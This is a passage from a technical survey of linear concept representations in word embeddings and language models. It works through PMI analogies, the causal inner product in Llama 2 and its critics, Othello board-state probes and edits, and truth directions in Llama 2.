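Four words are enough to work through the whole model. Let royalty have strength 0.5 and gender 0.3. "King" and "queen" agree on royalty and disagree on gender, so they co-occur 1.5 × 0.7 = 1.05 times as often as chance, and their PMI is log 1.05 = 0.05. "Man" and "queen" disagree on both, so their ratio is 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 and their PMI is −1.05. The full PMI table is:

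| | man | woman | king | queen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **man** | 0.67 | 0.05 | −0.43 | −1.05 |
| **woman** | 0.05 | 0.67 | −1.05 | −0.43 |
| **king** | −0.43 | −1.05 | 0.67 | 0.05 |
| **queen** | −1.05 | −0.43 | 0.05 | 0.67 |

Its eigenvectors can be read off from the attributes. For example, the royalty eigenvector is 1 for the two royal words and −1 for the other two. All four are:

| Eigenvector | man | woman | king | queen | Eigenvalue |
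|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −0.76 |
| Royalty | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 2.20 |
| Gender | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 1.24 |
| Royalty × gender | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |

We get coordinates from these as in the cat-and-dog example, ignoring the minus sign of the constant's eigenvalue for now. That gives three nonzero numbers per word:

| Word | Constant | Royalty | Gender |
|---|---|---|---|
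| man | 0.44 | −0.74 | −0.56 |
| woman | 0.44 | −0.74 | 0.56 |
| king | 0.44 | 0.74 | −0.56 |
| queen | 0.44 | 0.74 | 0.56 |

A single set of vectors can't produce the negative eigenvalue, but word2vec's two sets can if the output vectors have −0.44 as their first coordinate. The dot product of the input and output vectors for "man" is then −0.19 + 0.55 + 0.31 = 0.67, as in the table. PMI tables from real text also have negative eigenvalues, and Allen and Hospedales argue from this that a word's input and output vectors must differ. In the symmetric model, the constant eigenvector's eigenvalue is always negative because (1 + s)(1 − s) is less than 1, although Korchinski and colleagues call this eigenvector the top one.

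The constant coordinate doesn't affect analogies, because it is the same for every word and cancels from every offset. The offset from "man" to "woman" is (0, 0, 1.1), and so is the offset from "king" to "queen", so woman − man + king gives exactly the coordinates of "queen".

Shorter embeddings lose the weaker attributes first, as they lost the difference between cats and dogs. With only the constant and royalty coordinates, "man" and "woman" would be identical, so the analogy requires the third dimension.

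### Why the logarithm matters

The result changes if we factorise the table of ratios without taking the logarithm. The eigenvectors are the same, but their eigenvalues are now 4 for the constant, 2 for royalty, 1.2 for gender and 0.6, instead of zero, for royalty × gender.

Multiplying out the factors shows why. If two words have royalty values a and a′ and gender values b and b′, the ratio for the pair is

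(1 + 0.5aa′)(1 + 0.3bb′) = 1 + 0.5aa′ + 0.3bb′ + 0.15aa′bb′.

The final term depends on both attributes and gives each word an extra coordinate that is positive for "man" and "queen" and negative for "woman" and "king". The PMI table has no such term because the logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, each of which depends on only one attribute.

With three dimensions, the ratio table still gives a perfect parallelogram. With a fourth, the offset from "man" to "woman" becomes (0, 0, 1.10, −0.77) and the offset from "king" to "queen" becomes (0, 0, 1.10, 0.77), so their cosine similarity falls from 1 to 0.33. The sum woman − man + king is now closer to "king" (a distance of 1.34) than to "queen" (1.55). The analogy therefore fails unless the scoring rule excludes "king", even though the four-dimensional embedding reproduces the ratio table perfectly.

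With d attributes, the PMI table has at most d + 1 nonzero eigenvalues, and the parallelograms are exact whatever the strengths. The ratio table has an eigenvalue for every combination of attributes, proportional to the product of their strengths. If the strengths are small and similar, all the single attributes rank above all the combinations, so an embedding with few dimensions contains only single attributes and the analogies still work. If the strengths vary widely, a combination can outrank a single attribute. For example, two attributes with strengths of 0.9 and 0.8 have a combined strength of 0.72, which ranks above a single attribute with a strength of 0.2. The embedding then includes the combination, which distorts offsets, before the weak attribute.

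Korchinski and colleagues confirmed this in simulations with eight attributes of widely varying strength. PMI embeddings solved every analogy once they had at least eight dimensions, whereas embeddings from the ratio table became less accurate with more dimensions.

### Tests on Wikipedia

Korchinski and colleagues then built both PMI and ratio embeddings from Wikipedia, with a vocabulary of 10,000 words, and scored them on the Google analogy test. They added 0.01 to every ratio before taking logarithms, since many word pairs never co-occur. As the model predicts, the PMI embeddings did better than the ratio embeddings, and their accuracy rose with dimension and then levelled off.

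The eigenvalues of the Wikipedia table also resemble the model's. When the simulated attributes have nearly equal strengths, the eigenvalues fall into separate bands, with one for single attributes, one for pairs and so on. When the strengths vary more, the bands merge into one broad spread like Wikipedia's. Korchinski and colleagues see this spread as evidence against Arora and colleagues' isotropy assumption, which would make the main eigenvalues of the PMI table equal.

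A real vocabulary doesn't contain every combination of attributes, and real counts are noisy. In a simulation with 12 attributes and 4,096 possible words, Korchinski and colleagues kept a random 15% of the words, which removed over 97% of the co-occurrence table, and added noise to the rest. Accuracy was still excellent with 12 or more dimensions.

The structure is robust to noise because an attribute affects every cell of the table consistently, while random errors follow no pattern. An attribute's eigenvalue therefore grows in proportion to the number of words, but the largest eigenvalue due to noise grows only with the square root of that number. With all 4,096 words, an attribute with a strength of 0.5 has an eigenvalue of about 2,250. Random errors with a standard deviation of 1 in every cell, which is larger than most of the values in the four-word table, produce eigenvalues of at most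 about 128. Noise causes problems once the embedding has enough dimensions to include many of the eigenvectors with these smaller eigenvalues.

### Removing the analogy pairs from the data

Korchinski and colleagues credit Chiang, Camacho-Collados and Pardos (2020) with showing that analogies do not depend on sentences that mention both words of a pair. Chiang and colleagues removed every co-occurrence of the pairs that exemplify a relation, such as "king" with "queen" and "man" with "woman", and the analogies survived.

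Korchinski and colleagues ran a similar test on the Wikipedia table. For each relation in the Google test, they erased the co-occurrences of its pairs, such as each capital with its country, and rebuilt the embeddings. They also erased these co-occurrences for all the relations at once. Accuracy fell only slightly.

In the four-word table, setting the man–woman and king–queen cells to 0, the value for chance co-occurrence, leaves every eigenvector unchanged and moves the gender eigenvalue only from 1.24 to 1.29. The embeddings can still distinguish the genders because "king" co-occurs more with "man" (−0.43) than with "woman" (−1.05), and "queen" does the opposite. The offset between two words depends on how differently they co-occur with the rest of the vocabulary, so how often they co-occur with each other hardly matters.

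The erased cells matter even less in a larger vocabulary. Eight attributes give 256 words, and the experiment erases one of the 256 cells in each row. The attribute eigenvalues are on the order of 256, while the erasure can shift them by at most about 16 times the size of a typical erased value. Embeddings can therefore encode a relation between two words that never occurred together in training. Geometric memory also involves relations that the network never saw directly, but it may need every training fact.

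### The order in which training learns the eigenvectors

All of this describes the best embeddings for a given table. Word2vec reaches its embeddings through many small adjustments. Karkada and colleagues worked out the order in which a close relative of word2vec learns its own.

They replaced the logarithms in word2vec's training objective with a simpler formula that is accurate when dot products are small, and gave each word a single vector. They also chose the weights so that every pair of words counted equally. Training then amounts to minimising the squared difference between the dot products and a fixed table with the entries

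2(r − 1)/(r + 1),

where r is the ratio of a pair's co-occurrence to chance. Near r = 1 this is almost the same as the PMI, but when two words never co-occur, the entry is −2 instead of minus infinity, so rare pairs no longer dominate the fit. The best d-dimensional embeddings come from the top d eigenvectors of this table.

In the four-word example, this table gives eigenvalues of 2.08 for royalty, 1.13 for gender and 0.06 for royalty × gender. The mixed term is small but isn't zero, so the parallelogram is very nearly exact.

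Training starts with embeddings close to zero. The contribution of each eigenvector grows slowly at first, then quickly, and then levels off at its eigenvalue λ. This takes a time of about

(1/λ) log(λ/s₀²),

where s₀² is the size of the contribution at the start. If s₀² is 0.0001, the embeddings learn royalty after 4.8 units of time, gender after 8.2 and the mixed term only after 112. Someone who stopped training at 20 units would get an almost perfect parallelogram, with hardly any of the distortion from the mixed term. Researchers call this preference for the top eigenvectors spectral bias.

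Karkada and colleagues trained these simplified models on 2 billion tokens of English Wikipedia. The embeddings developed much as word2vec's did and performed similarly on analogies. Each of the top directions corresponded to a recognisable topic, so the models learned broad subject matter before finer distinctions.

The exact formula for the timing assumes that the embeddings start aligned with the eigenvectors, although the general result covers training from very small starting values. The order may also depend on the training objective. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025), which studies a simplified language model, reports that a weighted squared error makes the model learn all components at the same time. Word2vec also weights pairs unequally, and for most such weightings Karkada and colleagues can't say which approximation training finds. Their case for applying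 the theory to word2vec therefore depends on how closely the experiments match its predictions.

### What the attribute model leaves out

Korchinski and colleagues list words with several senses as a limitation. The co-occurrence counts for "bank" combine its river and money senses, so no single list of attributes describes them. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest that this is why the analogy "open is to closed as high is to low" is unlikely to hold in word vectors, even though it makes sense to a reader. All four words have many senses, and the offsets between their vectors depend on all of them.

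The model also treats attributes as independent, but some apply only to certain words. For example, a noun can name an animal, but only animals can be mammals or birds. The simplest version assigns a gender to every word, including "carburettor". Korchinski and colleagues partly solve this by adding a third, neutral value, which keeps the original gender eigenvector and creates an extra one that separates gendered from neutral words. They leave hierarchies of attributes to future work. Continuous concepts such as the year, which a later section covers, also don't fit a list of yes-or-no attributes.

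The model accounts for some of the failures in the previous section but not others. It predicts a shared offset only when every pair changes the same attributes. Going from "car" to "engine" probably changes different attributes from going from "tree" to "leaf", which would explain the 3% accuracy on wholes and parts. Word formation is harder to explain. Korchinski and colleagues give adjective versus noun as an example of an attribute, so all pairs like "happy" and "happiness" should differ by the same single change. Yet word-formation questions were among the hardest on BATS. One possible reason is that part of speech and meaning don't affect a word's neighbours independently. The Wikipedia experiments provide little evidence on this because they used only the Google test, which has few relations of this kind.

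## Concept directions from word pairs in large language models

A language model's activations for a word depend on context, but its output layer has a fixed vector for each token, used to predict the next token. Park and colleagues used these output vectors to find concept directions in Llama 2, and proved that the directions are linked to both probing and steering. Their theory depends on a special way of measuring angles, and critics argue that this measure makes almost any two concepts look unrelated.

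### Output vectors and counterfactual pairs

The last layer of a language model turns a text x into an activation h(x). Each token y has an output vector u(y) of the same length (4,096 numbers in the smallest Llama 2 model). The probability that y comes next is proportional to exp(h(x) · u(y)), a formula called the softmax. Activations and output vectors belong to separate spaces, and a concept can have a direction in each.

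Park and colleagues define a concept as anything that can change in isolation, such as gender or language. A counterfactual pair is two words that differ only in that concept, such as "king" and "queen". If the offsets u(queen) − u(king), u(woman) − u(man) and so on are parallel, their common direction g is the concept's direction in the output space. Two concepts are causally separable if they can vary independently of each other. Gender and language (English or French) are separable because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" all exist.

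The link to probing takes one line. If the next word is either "king" or "queen", everything else in the softmax cancels, and

log P(queen)/P(king) = h · (u(queen) − u(king)) = α h · g,

where α is a positive number that depends on the pair. So g acts as a linear probe on the activation, and the same g works for every pair.

Adding a steering vector v to h changes these log-odds by α v · g. To change gender and nothing else, v must have a positive dot product with g and a zero dot product with the direction of every separable concept. In general, g itself doesn't meet the second condition. Suppose the output vectors have only two dimensions.

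| Word | Output vector | After transformation |
|---|---|---|
| king | (−2, −1) | (−1, −1) |
| queen | (0, −1) | (1, −1) |
| roi | (0, 1) | (−1, 1) |
| reine | (2, 1) | (1, 1) |

The gender offset is (2, 0) in both languages, and the offset from English to French is (2, 2) for both genders. Adding (1, 0) to the activation, along the gender direction, raises the log-odds of "queen" over "king" by 2, but it also raises the log-odds of "roi" over "king" by 2. Adding (1, −1) instead raises the log-odds of "queen" over "king" by the same amount without changing the log-odds of either French word over its English equivalent.

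### The causal inner product

The gender and language offsets are 45 degrees apart in the second column and perpendicular in the third. Training can't determine which column's vectors a model learns, because both give the same probabilities. If we multiply every output vector by an invertible matrix A and every activation by the inverse transpose of A, their dot products don't change, so the model's probabilities don't either. Here A turns an output vector (x, y) into (x − y, y), and its inverse transpose turns an activation (a, b) into (a, a + b).

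Park and colleagues therefore look for an inner product, a rule for measuring lengths and angles, that makes the directions of all causally separable concepts perpendicular. They call it a causal inner product. To estimate one, they assume that knowing the value of one concept for a word drawn at random from the vocabulary hardly helps to predict the value of a separable concept. For example, knowing that a word is French hardly helps to predict its gender.

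A simple case shows where this leads. Suppose each output vector is the average vector plus a sum of concept directions, whose coefficients are uncorrelated across the vocabulary. If the columns of a square matrix G are these directions and S is the diagonal matrix of the coefficients' variances, then the covariance matrix of the output vectors is Cov(u) = GSGᵀ. It follows that GᵀCov(u)⁻¹G = S⁻¹, which is zero everywhere off the diagonal. The directions are therefore perpendicular under the inner product

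⟨a, b⟩ = aᵀ Cov(u)⁻¹ b.

In the example, Cov(u) has rows (2, 1) and (1, 1), and its inverse has rows (1, −1) and (−1, 2). With this inverse, the inner product of (2, 0) and (2, 2) is 0. Multiplying the gender offset (2, 0) by the inverse gives (2, −2), the steering direction that does not change language. In the transformed space, the gender offset and this steering vector both become (2, 0), so the same vector can be used for both reading and steering.

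The assumption determines the inner product only up to one scaling factor per dimension. Park and colleagues set all of these factors to 1 without a principled reason. The resulting transformation is called whitening because it gives the output vectors equal variance in every direction.

The inverse covariance gives the steering vector here because Park and colleagues started from differences between output vectors, which are natural probes. In Sadeghi and Becker's experiments, it gave the probe because they started from differences between activations, which are natural steering vectors.

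### The Llama 2 experiment

Park and colleagues tested 27 concepts, mostly from BATS, with 4 to 63 word pairs each. They could use only single-token words, which ruled out "princess". For each concept, they averaged the offsets of all pairs but one and measured how far the remaining pair's offset extended in the direction of that average.

For 26 of the 27 concepts, the real pairs were much better aligned than 100,000 random pairs. The exception was wholes and parts, such as "bus" and "seats". Word formation, such as "able" to "unable", passed this time, but with only five pairs like that one. This test is also easier than an analogy question, because an offset only has to be better aligned than a random one, not lead to the exact word.

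Most pairs of concepts were close to perpendicular under the causal inner product. The exceptions were mostly related concepts, such as different verb endings. The ordinary dot product gave a similar result in Llama 2, except that the direction from common to rare words overlapped with many unrelated concepts. In Google's Gemma-2B, only the causal inner product showed a sensible pattern.

The output directions also worked as probes. The French-to-Spanish direction, computed only from word pairs, separated the last-layer activations of French Wikipedia passages from those of Spanish ones. The gender direction did not separate the two languages.

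To test steering, Park and colleagues added the gender vector to the last-layer activation for 15 prompts that the model would complete with "king". This raised the log-odds of "queen" over "king" but left those of "King" over "king" unchanged. By the softmax formula, the change in log-odds is the same for every prompt, so this part of the experiment only checks a few dot products. The model's top choice, however, depends on the prompt. At the highest steering strength, the top choice after "Long live the" was "queen", and "king" dropped out of the top five. After "In a monarchy, the ruler is usually a", the top choice was "woman", with "queen" second.

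### Categories as polytopes

Many concepts have no convenient word pairs. "Is an animal", for example, has no natural opposite. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) gives truthfulness as another example and points out that a single pair can fit several concepts.

In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2025) extend the theory to concepts such as "animal". They estimate a vector for "animal" from the whitened output vectors of many animal words, and this vector has a meaningful length as well as a direction. A category with several options, such as mammal, bird and fish, is represented by a polytope, a flat-sided shape whose corners are the vectors for the options. They prove that k options form a simplex (a triangle for three, a tetrahedron for four)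 if the model can assign them any mix of probabilities.

Park and colleagues also prove that the offset from a category to a subcategory is perpendicular to the category's own vector. For example, if "animal" is (2, 0), "mammal" could be (2, 1) and "bird" (2, −1). The offset from "animal" to "mammal" is then (0, 1), which is perpendicular to (2, 0). This offset should affect which animal word the model produces, but not whether it produces one. They tested this on 957 concepts from WordNet, a database that sorts English words into nested categories, and found the predicted pattern in Gemma.

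### The random-concept objection

Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2024), in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, argue that these results would appear with almost any concepts. They ran the original code on five nonsense categories of around 100 unrelated objects each and found similar right angles and simplices. They also found these patterns for real animal categories after replacing the model's output vectors with random ones.

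One reason is that random vectors in many dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular. Their cosine similarity averages 0 with a standard deviation of 1/√n in n dimensions, which is 0.022 for Gemma-2B's 2,048 dimensions. Simplices arise just as easily, since any four points that don't lie in a plane form a tetrahedron.

Whitening could also make all the token vectors perpendicular if a model had as many dimensions as tokens, and any made-up hierarchy would then fit the theorem. Golechha and colleagues invent a category called "blegg" that contains the tokens a, b and c, with a subcategory "lant" that contains only a. If the three tokens have the vectors (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), the average for "blegg" is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). The offset from that average to "lant" is (2/3, −1/3, −1/3). Its dot product with the average is 0, so the two are perpendicular. Golechha and colleagues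 add the vectors instead of averaging them, which doesn't give 0, but their point holds for averages. Real models have far more tokens than dimensions, so the effect is only approximate in them.

The critics also found that "joy" and "sadness" looked perpendicular, although one would expect opposites to point in opposite directions. Replying under an earlier version of the objection, *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, an author of the criticised paper pointed out that the plot did not use an estimated vector for "joy". With one, the cosine similarity between "joy" and "sadness" was 0.22, about ten times the typical value for random vectors, though still not negative. Park and colleagues also argued that some contexts make both "sad" and "joy" more likely, so the two needn't be opposites under the causal inner product. The critics remained worried about steering,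 since subtracting "sadness" would then not add "joy".

The reply accepted that the original experiments lacked baselines and described three new ones. The first gave each subcategory a random parent category, and the right angles disappeared. Lee and colleagues consider this result almost trivial, because if "mammal" and a random parent are perpendicular and equally long, the offset between them always has a cosine similarity of −0.71 with the parent. The second baseline shuffled the output vectors among the words, so that a parent might contain "dog", "sandwich", "running" and "France", and its child only the first three. The right angles survived because the parent still contained the child's words, as in the "blegg" example.

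In the third, Park and colleagues estimated parent and child from different words. The right angles disappeared for shuffled vectors but remained for the real ones. This is the most convincing part of the reply, because it shows that animal words not used to estimate the "animal" vector still contain about the right amount of it. It doesn't show that the right angles between unrelated concepts are meaningful, since whitening and high dimensions could produce those anyway.

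The hierarchical pattern may not require a separate mechanism either. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* obtained nearly the same right angles from a model based only on word co-occurrence, and shuffling the parent concepts made them disappear.

Whitening can also discard useful information. *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (2025) compared the positions of words along concept directions with human ratings and found correlations of 0.3 to 0.7, which fell after whitening. The paper suggests that this happens because people's judgements of different qualities overlap, and whitening removes the matching overlap between directions. *Concepts Whisper* (2026) found that using directions based on the causal inner product made no measurable difference to transferring concepts between languages, across 17 models and four language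 pairs.

### Why the softmax and gradient descent favour parallel offsets

Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, give two reasons why the offsets in a language model should be parallel. In their model of text, a context determines some yes-or-no concepts and leaves others open, and the next word determines all of them. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" determines that the next word is royal but leaves its gender open.

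If gender is independent of the other concepts, then in any context that leaves gender open, a well-trained model should assign the same odds to "queen" over "king" as to "woman" over "man". By the softmax formula, the offsets of the two word pairs must then have the same dot product with the activation of every such context, so they agree in all the directions these activations span. This is the ratio argument from word embeddings, with whole contexts in place of neighbouring words.

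Real concepts are rarely independent, so Jiang and colleagues also consider contexts that settle gender. If the next word must be female, the correct probability of "king" is zero, and the softmax can only approach zero as the dot products grow without limit. Let v be the offset from "king" to "queen", and let h₁ and h₀ be the activations of a female and a male context. In a simplified version of the training objective, each step of gradient descent changes v by a small multiple of

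exp(−h₁ · v) h₁ − exp(h₀ · v) h₀.

The offset from "man" to "woman" also changes by a combination of the same two activations. As the offsets grow, their initial differences matter less, and both approach the direction that separates h₁ from h₀ by the widest margin. Jiang and colleagues prove that the cosine similarity between the offsets tends to 1. If the activations are trained too, and all the vectors start perpendicular and equally long, the offset h₁ − h₀ also lines up with v. The ordinary dot product would then be enough to match steering vectors to probes, which may be why it works fairly well in Llama 2.

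The proof covers only a small part of the training problem and handles one concept at a time. Simulations with three to seven concepts and random dependencies between them suggest that the result holds more widely, since the average cosine similarity between offsets was at least 0.97. In Llama 2, Jiang and colleagues compared the model's activations for the same sentences in two languages. The offset from French to Spanish matched the related output directions better than unrelated ones, but far less closely than in the simulations.

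These proofs and those of Park and colleagues assume that the log-odds of two words are a dot product with the activation, which is true only at the last layer. An activation from an earlier layer passes through non-linear steps before the dot product with the output vectors, so equal odds no longer imply equal offsets. A middle layer could store gender along a curve that later layers straighten out, so the evidence for linear features in middle layers comes only from experiments.

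### Which transformations leave a representation the same

The dispute over whitening is partly about what should count as a property of the representation. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, argue that the linear representation hypothesis is a family of claims that differ in which transformations of the space they treat as leaving the representation unchanged.

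| Word | Activation | Second number × 4 |
|---|---|---|
| dog | (3, −1) | (3, −4) |
| dogs | (3, 1) | (3, 4) |
| cat | (1, −1) | (1, −4) |
| cats | (1, 1) | (1, 4) |

A probe that reads the second number classifies a word as plural if the number is positive. After the stretch, a probe with a quarter of the weight gives the same scores. If the next layer also divides the second number by 4, the model's output doesn't change either. Both animals still have the same plural offset, though it is now (0, 8) instead of (0, 2). But the stretch changes every cosine similarity. For "dog" and "dogs" it falls from 0.80 to −0.28, for "cat" and "cats" from 0 to −0.88, and for "dog" and "cats" from 0.45 to −0.63. For "dog" and "cat" it rises from 0.89 to 0.92.

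Yao and colleagues compare three sets of transformations, each of which also allows shifting all the activations by the same amount.

| Transformations that count as no change | What they preserve |
|---|---|
| Any invertible linear map | Parallel offsets, and whether a linear probe exists |
| Rotations, reflections and uniform scaling | Also the angles between directions |
| Rotations and reflections only | Also lengths and distances |

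If pairs of words share an offset, they still share one after any invertible linear map. Whether two concepts are perpendicular depends on the choice of inner product. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes a related theorem from 2024. Under certain conditions, if several models give the same output probabilities, linear properties hold either in all of them or in none.

Probes and steering vectors also transform in opposite ways. In the example, the offset became four times longer and the probe's weights four times smaller. Both are lists of numbers of the same length, so researchers often compare them directly or use one as the other, which assumes a particular inner product. The same problem can arise within a single study. Yao and colleagues cite work by Arditi and colleagues on how language models refuse requests. That work added a vector to activations, where the vector's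 length matters, and also removed the vector's direction from them, where it doesn't. Both methods worked, but they test slightly different claims about a "refusal direction".

Yao and colleagues agree that the angles in a trained model are facts about that model, since it has one particular set of weights. But they argue that anyone who wants to generalise from those angles must first show that they stay the same across training runs. Llama 2 and Gemma-2B differ under the ordinary dot product, which suggests that angles don't always carry over from one model to another.

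## Board positions and truth: directions found by probes and tested by intervention

The theorems of the previous section don't apply before a language model's last layer, so researchers studying earlier layers have to find a direction with a probe and then change the activations along it to see whether the network uses it. Two well-studied examples are directions for board positions in a network that learned the board game Othello from lists of moves, and directions that separate true statements from false ones. The results of probing and intervention agree closely for the Othello network but often disagree for truth.

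### A network trained only on Othello moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each game was a list of squares, such as "E3", with no description of the board, colours or rules, and the network learned to predict the next square.

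After training, the network's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. To check that it hadn't memorised the games, Li and colleagues trained another copy without any games that began with C5, one of the four possible opening moves, and its error rate was 0.02%.

They then trained probes to read each square as black, white or empty from the activation at a single layer. Linear probes got more than 20% of squares wrong at every layer, not much better than probes on an untrained network (27 to 29%). A small non-linear probe got 1.7% wrong at the best layer. Li and colleagues concluded that the network represented the board in a non-linear form.

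### "Mine" and "yours" instead of black and white

*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) used the same network but changed the labels. Its linear probes classified each disc as "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent.

| Probe | Accuracy at the worst layer (%) | Accuracy at the best layer (%) |
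|---|---|---|
| Linear: black, white, empty | 62.2 | 75.0 |
| Non-linear: black, white, empty | 63.4 | 98.7 |
| Linear: mine, yours, empty | 90.9 | 99.6 |

A simplified case shows why the labels matter so much. Suppose the activation contains two numbers for a disc. The first, m, is 1 if the disc is "mine" and −1 if it is "yours". The second, t, is 1 if Black is about to move and −1 if White is. The disc's colour is then:

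| | Black to move (t = 1) | White to move (t = −1) |
|---|---|---|
| **Mine (m = 1)** | black | white |
| **Yours (m = −1)** | white | black |

A linear probe for "mine" only has to read m. A linear probe for "black" would need a score am + bt + c that is positive in both black cells and negative in both white ones. No such probe exists, because the scores of the two black cells add up to 2c and so do those of the two white cells, so 2c would have to be both positive and negative. A non-linear probe can use |m + t|, which is 2 for black discs and 0 for white ones.

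The black-and-white probe's 75% accuracy is less impressive than it sounds, because about 53% of squares in Li and colleagues' data were empty. A probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of every disc at random would be right about 76% of the time.

*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found almost the same accuracies for "mine" and "yours", and the linear probe worked even on a one-layer network. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) tested other language models with different methods and also found that they predict moves well when trained on many games.

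Lee and colleagues cite Othello as a case where the choice of feature decides whether a representation looks linear. The choice of dataset could do the same, since someone who trained a probe only on Black's turns would find the colours easy to read, because "mine" would always mean black. Nanda and colleagues give an example from physics. If a neuron held the square of the distance between two objects, one could call this a non-linear representation of distance or, equally, a linear representation of squared distance, which is the quantity used in Newton's law of gravity.

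This flexibility could make the linear representation hypothesis too easy to defend, because almost any failed probe could be blamed on the wrong choice of feature. Othello provides independent reasons to prefer the new labels. The legal moves depend on where the current player's and the opponent's discs are, and the rules are the same for both colours. Nanda and colleagues also found parts of the network that take information only from the current player's moves, and others that take it only from the opponent's. The strongest evidence comes from editing the activations.

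### Editing the board

Suppose a row contains one of my discs, then one of yours, then an empty square. I can legally play on the empty square because this would trap your disc. If your disc were mine, that row would no longer make the move legal. So if the network uses the directions that the probes found, changing "yours" to "mine" in its activations should change the moves it predicts.

Li and colleagues had done this by repeatedly adjusting the activations until their non-linear probe reported the edited board. Nanda and colleagues simply added a multiple of the linear probe's vector at each layer. Both teams tested 1,000 positions. If the edited board had eight legal moves, they took the network's eight most probable moves and counted both the illegal moves on this list and the legal moves missing from it. The average number of errors was:

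| Edit | No intervention | Non-linear probe | Adding a vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change a disc's colour | 2.72 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Remove a disc | 2.73 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

Every illegal move on the list displaces a legal one and so counts as two errors, which means that an average of 0.10 errors is about one wrong move per 20 boards. The test was whether the predicted moves changed to match the edited board, not whether the probe's score rose. Li and colleagues' edits also worked on boards that no legal game could produce, with an average of 0.06 errors, so the network can't have been recalling similar positions from training.

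The edits had to cover several layers to work. Nanda and colleagues suggest that later layers may still use information that earlier layers wrote before the edit, or that the network partly reverses the edit. The board also doesn't explain every prediction. From about the middle of the game, the correct legal moves could sometimes be read from an earlier layer than the complete board, and this happened more often as the game went on. Editing the board still worked in these late positions (0.11 errors, against 1.99 without an edit). The network may therefore combine the board with simpler shortcuts, such as checking whether an empty square is surrounded by the current player's discs.

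### Directions for true and false statements

Researchers can check an Othello probe against the actual board, but it is harder to tell what a truth probe has found, because true statements tend to differ from false ones in other ways too. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) tried to separate truth from these other properties in three Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters.

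They used simple statements that the models were likely to get right. Some were about which country a city is in, some were about what Spanish words mean, and others compared numbers, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four". They also negated statements with "not" and joined them with "and" or "or". For comparison, they built a dataset of text that made no factual claims but ended in either a likely or an unlikely token. A probe trained on this dataset should learn to detect probable text.

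To find where a model might store a statement's truth, they gave it the false statement "The city of Chicago is in Canada" and asked it to label the statement true or false. They then replaced one activation at a time with the corresponding one from a run with "Toronto" instead of "Chicago". Some of the replacements that moved the answer towards "true" were at the end of the statement, after the model had read all of it. For the 13-billion-parameter model, they chose the activation at the full stop in layer 15.

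Their main method, mass-mean probing, uses the mean difference Δμ from the first section as a probe. They corrected it for other sources of variation only when testing on the same kind of statement the probe was trained on. In the two larger models, these probes were about as accurate as logistic regression and often transferred well between topics. Probes trained only on number comparisons classified over 95% of the Spanish translations correctly.

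The probes trained on probable text did worse than chance on some datasets. Many negated statements are more probable when they are false. For example, the most likely continuation of "Paris is not in" is "France". The correlation between probability and truth was −0.89 for negated translations, compared with 0.95 for ordinary ones. The better probes must therefore have been detecting something other than probability. Marks and Tegmark accept that this might be a property close to truth, such as being commonly believed, rather than truth itself.

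### What happens when a truth direction is added

Marks and Tegmark then added each probe's vector to the model's activations on false Spanish translations and measured how much more likely the model was to label them true. Suppose the probability of "true" minus the probability of "false" averages 0.8 for true statements and −0.6 for false ones. If adding the vector raises the average for false statements to 0.5, it closes 1.1 of the 1.4-point gap, or 79%. The actual percentages follow.

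| Training statements | 13B, logistic regression | 13B, mean difference | 70B, logistic regression | 70B, mean difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 13 | 77 | 55 | 58 |
| Cities and negated cities | 33 | 85 | 61 | 81 |
| "Larger than" | 28 | 71 | 61 | 67 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | 7 | 26 | 54 | 66 |
| Probable and improbable text | 5 | 70 | 18 | 68 |

The two methods' truth probes were about equally accurate on these translations, but their vectors had very different effects in the smaller model. Part of the difference may come from the vectors' lengths. Marks and Tegmark scaled each vector so that, according to its own probe, adding it turned the average false statement into the average true one. For logistic regression, this gives the projection of the mean difference onto the probe's direction, which can't be longer than the mean difference. But Sadeghi and Becker matched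 vectors by how much they disturbed the model, and they also found that the mean difference steered truthfulness better.

The table contains two other mismatches between reading and steering. Adding "smaller than" statements to the training data made the probes more accurate on Spanish translations, but in the 13-billion-parameter model it reduced the effect of the mean difference from 71% to 26%. The mean difference for probable text was a poor probe for truth, but it steered almost as well as some of the truth vectors. Marks and Tegmark suggest this is because nearly all the true translations were also probable. If so, a successful intervention on these statements can't show whether the vector represents truth or probability. Repeating the test on negated translations would help to separate the two.

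### Negation and a second truth direction

The philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann had already shown that an earlier truth classifier, trained on statements without "not", failed on negated ones. They concluded that it had learned some property that merely accompanied truth in its training data. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explain the failure with two directions. They approximate the activation of a statement on topic i as

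a ≈ μᵢ + τ t_G + τp t_P,

where μᵢ is the average activation for the topic, τ is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and p is 1 for ordinary statements and −1 for negated ones. The general truth direction t_G always points from false to true. The other direction, t_P, reverses when the statement contains "not".

Suppose t_G is (1, 0), t_P is (0, 1), and the topic's average is zero. A probe trained on ordinary statements would then learn the direction (1, 1).

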